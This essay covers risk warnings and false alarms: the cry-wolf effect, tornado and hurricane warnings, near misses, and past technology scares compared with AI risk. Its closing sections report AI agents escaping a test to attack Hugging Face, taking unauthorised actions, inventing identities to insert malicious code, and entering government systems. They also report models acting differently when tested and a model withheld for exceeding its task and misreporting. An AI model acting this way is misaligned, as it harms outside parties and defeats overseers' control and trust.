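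Later researchers proposed studying how different groups regard one another's reactions, without treating any group as the standard. That avoids the objection, but it doesn't tell officials whether a reaction is too strong or too weak, which is what they most need to know. A more practical solution is to say whose assessment is the standard and when they made it. By the standard of the 1989 Southwood report, public fear of mad cow disease was exaggerated, but after 1996 it was clear that ministers had played down a real danger.

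Public concern is also less arbitrary than it may seem. *Social amplification of risk*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, found that media coverage and public perceptions strongly affected the social and economic consequences, but that this amplification was systematically related to the features of each event. Using the same kind of data, Ortwin Renn and his colleagues reported in 1992 that press coverage was roughly proportional to physical damage. The number of people exposed influenced public perceptions more than the number killed or injured, which is reasonable if people are worried about what could happen next.

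Fear of a technology can fade before people's opinion of its benefits recovers. According to *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, Lynn Frewer and her colleagues found that people saw GM food as riskier when media coverage increased and less risky when it fell, but their opinion of its benefits remained lower for at least a year.

In 2022 Kasperson and colleagues accepted that they had produced a framework, not a predictive theory. The framework can fit almost any outcome because it allows every messenger to raise or lower concern. This makes it a good checklist for investigating a scare, but little help in predicting whether the next one will spread.

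### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

Many officials fear the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings after earlier ones proved false. In laboratory experiments described in a 1984 book, the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled the threat and then announced another. The volunteers generally showed weaker physical signs of fear the second time. However, people who are less frightened may still take precautions.

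Hurricanes Bertha and Fran both threatened South Carolina in the summer of 1996 but came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents and found that the false alarm for Bertha had little influence on whether people evacuated for Fran.

Tornadoes provide far more data, because American forecasters issue many warnings and about three-quarters of them are false. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the share of recent local warnings that had been false. After they allowed for the strength of each tornado and other differences, an increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. This is the most worrying evidence for the cry-wolf effect, but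 it is indirect, since casualty records do not show who heard a warning or took shelter.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 residents of American counties within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. People were less likely to have taken protective action in counties where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. The odds of acting fell by about 2 per cent for each extra percentage point in that share. If 60 per cent of residents would act in one county, about 50 per cent would act in a similar county where the share was 20 points higher.

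That would be a serious effect, but Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not find it. In four online surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, the actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on warnings. Those who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had. People mostly felt relief and gratitude when a tornado did not appear, and 58 per cent said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time. Such answers are weak evidence of what people will do, however, and 44 per cent also said they would be more critical of later warnings.

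### Why the results differ

In two studies, people's beliefs about how often false alarms occurred were a poor guide to the real rate. Respondents to surveys by Lim and colleagues estimated on average that 39 per cent of local warnings were false alarms, when the figure was about 87 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of Trainor and colleagues' interviewees thought false alarms were very rare in their area, although in most areas they made up more than half of warnings. A survey that measures only these beliefs therefore cannot show how people respond to the warnings they actually receive.

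Repeated false alarms might still affect people who could not state the ratio, which would explain Trainor's result. Lim's team was less likely to detect this, because nearly a third of their respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. But only 11 per cent of the households in Trainor's sample responded. Counties with many false alarms may also tend to have weak, brief tornadoes that are hard to forecast, and residents may have learned that those rarely hurt anyone.

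The cost of responding should matter too. Suppose sheltering in the bathroom and evacuating would each save a household $10,000 if the hazard arrived. Sheltering costs $10 worth of time, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of the hazard exceeds 0.1 per cent. Evacuating costs $1,000, so it is worthwhile only above 10 per cent. If extra false alarms reduce the chance that a warning is right from 15 to 8 per cent, the household should still shelter, but it should stop evacuating and would not be complacent to do so.

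*Behavioral Fatigue*, a review of whether people tire of precautions, says there are many reports of people dying because they had tired of evacuating for nothing. Expense cannot fully explain this fatigue, since Dow and Cutter found that false alarms had little effect even though evacuating is expensive. People can also stay home for other reasons. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, notes that 40 per cent of residents on the American Gulf Coast ignored mandatory evacuation orders before Hurricane Ike in 2008, despite a warning of "certain death".

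Dow and Cutter may have got their result partly because residents could see why the warning had failed. Anyone watching the news knew that the hurricanes were real and had turned aside. When Trainor's team asked people to define a false alarm, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning about something that did not develop, while 35 per cent described a warning with no good basis. Some of the second group thought forecasters had lied. People's definitions did not predict whether they took shelter, so the survey does not prove that explanations help.

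Experiments provide better evidence that people tolerate errors when a forecaster has been open about uncertainty. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, gave participants nightly advice on whether to salt a town's roads and asked them to decide. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated brought a large penalty if they froze. Participants followed the advice less and made worse decisions when it had produced many false alarms, but modestly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice, perhaps because a night without ice does not contradict a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of ice.

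*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, a similar study using a game, found that firm recommendations were better at persuading people to carry on as normal, while probabilities were better at persuading them to take the precaution, because firm warnings lost credibility when they proved false. Giving both a recommendation and a probability kept most of the benefit of each. The players in these experiments risked small sums and learned the result at once, so the advantage might be smaller for a family deciding whether to leave home.

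### Voters, near misses and the credit for prevention

Even a correct warning may earn little credit. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes for president in American counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. This supports Tabarrok's account of the prophet's paradox, though voters may overlook prevention rather than oppose it, since a stronger drain is harder to notice than a relief cheque.

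People can also draw the wrong lesson from near misses. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a space mission who had skipped some checks. Participants rated a manager whose mission had escaped disaster by luck almost as highly as one whose mission had simply succeeded, and much more highly than one whose mission had failed. In a simulation of driving a rover on Mars, people who knew about earlier near misses took more risk. NASA managers similarly grew used to foam striking the space shuttle during launch. In 2003, one such strike led to the loss of *Columbia* and the deaths of seven astronauts.

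How a near miss is described can affect how cautious people are afterward. In later experiments with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people became less cautious after hearing only that a past storm had done no damage, but more cautious when the account stressed how nearly it had caused harm. The decisions were hypothetical, but the result suggests that people who escaped Hurricane Ivan needed to hear how badly New Orleans would have flooded if the storm had not turned.

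### Issuing an uncertain warning

In *Fear of Fear* (2003), the risk consultants Sandman and Lanard argue that officials worry too much about frightening the public. Moderate fear helps people prepare, and most people can bear it if they have something useful to do. According to *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, mass panic is largely a myth, but fear of it has led officials to withhold information. Sandman and Lanard do accept that officials may face blame, partly because of the preparedness paradox.

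Forecasters who wait for stronger evidence raise fewer false alarms but miss more real events. American forecasters warn of about 70 per cent of tornadoes. If half of the public takes shelter when warned, the warnings protect people in 35 per cent of cases. Suppose forecasters adopted stricter rules that cut false alarms from 75 to 50 per cent of warnings, but then warned of only half of all tornadoes. On Trainor's estimate, the share of people sheltering would rise from 50 to about 62 per cent. The stricter warnings would therefore protect people in only 31 per cent of cases, although people would also spend fewer hours sheltering needlessly.

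Failing to evacuate before a volcanic eruption can do far more harm than a false alarm. In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated more than 70,000 people from around La Soufrière for months, but the large eruption they feared never came. In 1985 Colombian officials hesitated to evacuate the area around Nevado del Ruiz, partly because a false alarm would have been costly. The volcano erupted, and mudflows killed about 23,000 people. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that later judgements of the Guadeloupe evacuation were favourable, and recommends presenting alerts as signs of increased risk instead of predictions.

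The best-supported advice is to give the probability with a clear recommendation. It also makes sense to ask for cheap precautions early and save expensive ones for stronger evidence. Officials should say in the warning what would cause them to raise or cancel it, so that cancelling it does not look like an admission of error.

If the predicted harm does not happen, officials should explain why. They can fairly describe a storm that turned away at the last moment as a near miss. But if an instrument failed or a model was wrong, they should admit it, because if they call every mistake a lucky escape, people will have good reason to doubt the next warning.

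## What past alarms can and cannot say about AI risk

Many researchers and company heads now warn that artificial intelligence could kill enormous numbers of people, or even everyone. Some fear misuse by criminals or terrorists, and others fear misalignment, in which a highly capable system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Sceptics often answer that people have predicted technological doom many times before and the world is still here.

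### A century of failed apocalypses

Ben Landau-Taylor makes this argument in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay in Palladium magazine. He finds no popular fear that technology would end civilisation until after the First World War. In the 1860s some intellectuals worried about running out of coal, but the public barely noticed. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attack.

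The Second World War killed roughly 7 per cent of Europe's people. According to Landau-Taylor, so did the Thirty Years' War, which armies fought with pikes and muskets. Later generations expected radioactive cobalt bombs to poison the whole planet, overpopulation to cause mass famine in the 1970s, or industry to run out of metals. He sees the same sequence in each popular fear:

1. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it became extreme enough. Their logic is usually sound, given their assumptions.
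2. Some of them publish a vivid scenario set within the next decade or two. The arguments are looser, but the writers include caveats.
3. Campaigners, journalists and novelists spread the scenario without the caveats.
4. After 20 or 30 years people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument.

In his view, writers go wrong at the second stage, when they move from "possible" to "soon" without good reason. His AI example is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters. Many readers took the title as a prediction. The forecasters then added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, while their median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. Such caveats are honest, but they make forecasts hard to prove wrong.

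In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, James Lewis calls alarm about AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". He accepts, however, that nuclear weapons once threatened human survival.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) draws on the history of AI itself. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than people could design a still cleverer one, starting an "intelligence explosion". El Louadi writes that nobody had observed one sixty years later, that people had devised every major advance from 2023 to 2025, and that progress depended on increasing spending. The yearly improvement on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

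### Errors in the sceptics' record

Some of the predictions on these lists were not false. A 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people was roughly right, since the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. Lewis mocks the warning because COVID-19 killed 7 million people, but that figure includes only confirmed deaths, which understate the toll, as they did in the 2009 flu pandemic.

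Landau-Taylor counts pollution among the failed apocalypses, but he also writes that wealthy countries required industry to clean up and that manufacturers replaced the gases that destroy ozone. At least the ozone warning should be counted as an averted disaster. The fear of running out of metals was a better example of a false alarm. Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction should be assessed separately, so his history is a reason to demand a complete argument from people who predict doom, but it is not evidence that AI is safe.

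El Louadi's sixty years are weaker evidence than they seem. For most of that time no computer could have done AI research, so the conditions for Good's explosion did not exist. Only the last few years are a real test. Since El Louadi wrote, AI companies have reported that their systems do a growing share of their research under human direction. This weakens his claim that people do all the important work, though it is not an intelligence explosion. The MMLU figures also prove little, because a model near the maximum score of 100 per cent cannot keep gaining 16 points a year.

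### Extinction, experts and survivors

Few earlier alarms were about human extinction. Some Victorian doctors, for example, thought that railway travel could drive passengers mad. Plaintiffs in a 2008 lawsuit claimed that a new particle accelerator near Geneva might destroy the Earth, but physicists overwhelmingly rejected the idea. By contrast, in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the methods behind modern AI. The third, Yann LeCun, thinks the fear is misplaced.

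This makes the AI warning unusual, but not unique. Nuclear physicists warned about the bomb, and some of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had worked on the techniques needed to make them. People who build a technology may also be poor judges of how society will respond to it. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* gives the example of John von Neumann, who helped develop the atomic bomb. In 1955 he warned that by 1980 the globe would be dangerously small for the explosive power people would possess. Nuclear war did not follow, and deaths in wars involving states declined.

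Von Neumann could still have been right about the danger. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the world would have had about an even chance of avoiding one from 1955 to 2026 (0.99⁷¹ ≈ 0.49). Seventy-one years without nuclear war are strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10 per cent, but are not enough to distinguish a risk of 1 per cent from one close to zero.

Extinction raises a further problem, because nobody would be left to record it. If 1,000 civilisations each developed ten technologies, and each technology had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone in its civilisation, about 349 would survive (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349). Historians in all 349 would correctly report that no prediction of extinction had ever come true, just as they would if the technologies had been harmless.

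This argument explains why a clean record is weak evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence of danger. It also applies only to disasters that leave no survivors. Technologies capable of killing everyone would probably sometimes kill a tenth or a third of humanity instead, and the survivors would remember. No such disaster has happened, which is some evidence that earlier technologies were less dangerous than in the example. This is weaker evidence about AI, since some researchers expect an AI system to hide its aims until nobody could stop it.

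A fair history must also include warnings that people wrongly dismissed. British ministers reassured the public about mad cow disease, and tobacco companies disputed the link between smoking and cancer. But these examples do not show that an AI catastrophe is likely, because both hazards were already harming animals or people when the argument began. The share of alarms that were false depends heavily on which ones are counted, and few past alarms closely resemble the one about AI.

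### Who gains from alarm

Sceptics answer the point about expert support by arguing that insiders benefit from frightening people. Lewis thinks that companies and commentators use stories of apocalypse to attract attention. El Louadi argues that the largest firms present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety, and so escape rules on competition and privacy. He adds that talk of extinction distracts the public from the power those firms already have.

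AI companies can benefit from warning about their own products. Expensive safety rules can keep out smaller rivals, and warning that a product might be dangerously powerful also advertises its power. But companies can also gain from reassuring the public, as the tobacco industry did. A motive for making a claim does not show that the claim is false, and consultants who profited from Y2K still found genuine faults.

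Actions that cost the speaker money are better evidence of sincerity. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns about its behaviour. Bloomberg's economic analysts think such delays are especially costly when competitors sell models of similar quality, according to a Hong Kong news report, etnet's *【ＡＩ】彭博經濟研究：OpenAI推遲模型發布，凸顯人工智能安全競爭成本* (2026). The delay is therefore hard to explain as pure marketing. It suggests that OpenAI took this particular problem seriously, though it is little evidence of whether the company's leaders are right about extinction.

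### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are sceptical for different reasons. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in control. They think AI risk has no useful reference class and no precise model, so any stated probability of catastrophe is only a personal judgement. They do not argue that past alarms make this one false. If they are right, neither Lewis's list of failed panics nor the forecasters can establish how likely a catastrophe is.

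"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. It compares this to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out an impact. The paper predicts that ordinary business caution will catch most misaligned systems. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them quickly would fail in a minor job long before anybody gave it an important one.

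*AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier inventions. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor later regretted the word "normal" because some readers thought it meant that the effects would be predictable.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives US export restrictions on encryption software as an example of an unnecessary precaution. The government feared that the software would help criminals, and it opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later removed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

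Their second example is fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many unusual inputs to find security flaws. Fuzzers have long found far more flaws than people could by hand, and anyone can download one. They have mostly helped defenders, who can test their own systems more thoroughly than an outsider can. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore favour resilience, such as helping hospitals and power companies find their own weaknesses, over restricting who may have powerful AI.

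The comparison with fuzzing is limited because a fuzzer finds flaws but does not decide to exploit them. The paper also accepts that early internet worms gave attackers a large advantage for a time, and that many schools and hospitals remain poorly defended. But its case for resilience does not depend on AI being harmless, since better security would also help against a misaligned system.

### Loeb's lesson from Y2K

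The historian Loeb thinks that people who ask whether AI is another Y2K usually compare the wrong things. He thinks the predicted collapse matters less than what the repairs revealed about how much daily life had come to depend on computers that most people never saw. Even people who had never touched a computer needed the electricity grid and the banks, which relied on computers. In 1998 a presidential directive acknowledged that the United States increasingly relied on linked computer systems and that this had created new weaknesses.

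Loeb sees the same dependence forming as banks, telephone networks and oil companies adopt AI. He asks which of today's cheap technical standards will cause trouble in thirty years, as two-digit years did. His concern does not depend on superintelligence or any particular date. One practical precaution would be to keep a way of running essential services when the AI fails. The aluminium plant in Tasmania avoided damage in 1996 because its staff could still switch to manual control.

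A quiet outcome can also make people overconfident. In her newspaper column *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, Noonan passes on a friend's theory that people worried less about the later social harms of computers because the year 2000 had turned out well. Neither offers evidence, but it would be an easy mistake to make.

### Comparing the cases feature by feature

Comparing the features of past alarms shows in which respects each one is a useful guide to AI. A base rate cannot show this because it counts every alarm the same way.

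| Feature | Y2K | Ozone loss | Grey goo | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Fixed date | None, gradual damage | None | None, and forecasts differ by decades |
| Known mechanism | Yes | Yes, though early models missed the polar clouds | Only on paper | Clearer for misuse than for loss of control |
| Known fix | Yes | Yes, replace the gases | Do not build replicators | None that experts agree on |
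| Reversible | Mostly | Over many decades | No | Not if people lose control permanently |
| Testable in advance | Yes, by changing the clock | Partly, by experiments and measurements | No | Partly, on existing systems |
| Who warned | Engineers and consultants | Atmospheric chemists | An advocate of the technology | Researchers, company heads and campaigners |
| Who could profit from alarm | Consultants and suppliers | Makers of substitute gases | Authors and film-makers | Large AI firms and safety organisations |

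Y2K is the most popular comparison with AI risk, but one of the least helpful. Engineers knew what the fault was, how to repair it and when they had to finish. Their success in fixing a well-understood problem doesn't show that people can solve one whose solution is unknown.

Like the AI warning, the grey goo warning had no date and an irreversible worst case. But nobody has built even a primitive replicator, while hundreds of millions of people use AI systems that researchers can test, so the AI warning is easier to check and harder to dismiss as premature. These tests have a weakness that ozone measurements did not, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models but regard it as an engineering problem.

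The possibility of permanent harm favours precautions that are easy to undo, such as delaying one model for a few weeks. A licensing system might be much harder to undo, since governments do not readily give up powers.

### Warnings that events have tested

Several narrower warnings about AI can be judged now, but most predictions of extinction cannot, because they have no date or the date has not arrived.

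In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write plausible paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages while looking for misuse. When it published the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse, and two researchers had already released their own copy. The nine-month delay cannot explain why little happened after the release, so the warning was exaggerated for GPT-2. It was more accurate for later models. By 2025 the ratings company NewsGuard had counted more than 1,000 unreliable news websites written largely by AI. OpenAI had warned about misinformation, so people are wrong to cite the episode as a failed prediction of catastrophe.

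Critics also point to the amount of computation used to train models. Freethink notes that companies have passed 10²⁶ operations, which it describes as the supposed threshold of danger, without any disaster. However, the American government adopted that figure in 2023 as the point at which developers had to report their work, not as a forecast that every model above it would do harm. The absence of disaster is harder to explain for campaigners who wanted to ban models above a much lower threshold.

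A third warning is that chatbots will help amateurs make biological weapons. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted relevant laboratory work. Among those who could use AI models from mid-2025, 5.2 per cent (about four people) completed the core task, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five) of those who had only the internet. With so few successes, the trial cannot rule out a substantial effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so AI could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it.

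The result counts against the claim that those models had made such work easy for beginners. It fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which a chatbot cannot supply. It does not show what newer models could do, or how much they would help a trained biologist.

The evidence is strongest for the warning that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, would break rules to reach a goal. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, reported on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real actions without authorisation in 10 of 122 test runs, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release after tests*. In one of the worst cases,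 an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it.

The 8 per cent rate does not apply to everyday use. The institute found that some of the tasks were difficult or impossible to complete as intended, which gave the agents a reason to look for another way. But an agent also got into Australian government systems in June 2026 while doing ordinary research on health spending, after running into obstacles. The systems it first entered held only aggregate statistics. OpenAI took almost three months to tell the authorities.

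The warning that agents would exceed their authority has therefore proved correct, but the much larger claim that they will take control from people remains untested. The incidents also count against the "normal technology" view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected the main risks to come from deployed products, after a system had proved itself in less important work. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that were still being tested harmed an outside company.

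### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but in late September it announced that the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised task or telling users what it had done. According to etnet, the model was better than its predecessor at difficult work but worse at respecting limits. This is an exception to El Louadi's claim that standard techniques reduce serious alignment failures year after year.

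On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and had recently resumed it after cutting off their internet access.

Nobody can now observe what GPT-6.1 would have done if millions of customers had used it. It might have damaged other companies' systems or caused a few complaints. People should expect a quiet October in either case, because the model was not on sale. If GPT-6.2 also causes no trouble, its makers may have fixed a serious fault, or the fault may never have mattered much outside the laboratory.

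Tests can provide some of the missing evidence. Independent researchers could give both models the same tasks in a sealed environment and count how often each does something it wasn't authorized to do, much as Chrysler set its clocks forward to learn what Y2K would do. A large difference would show that the delay had removed a real fault. To estimate how much harm the delay prevented, the researchers would also need to know how often customers would have given GPT-6.1 such tasks and how many of its errors other safeguards would have caught.
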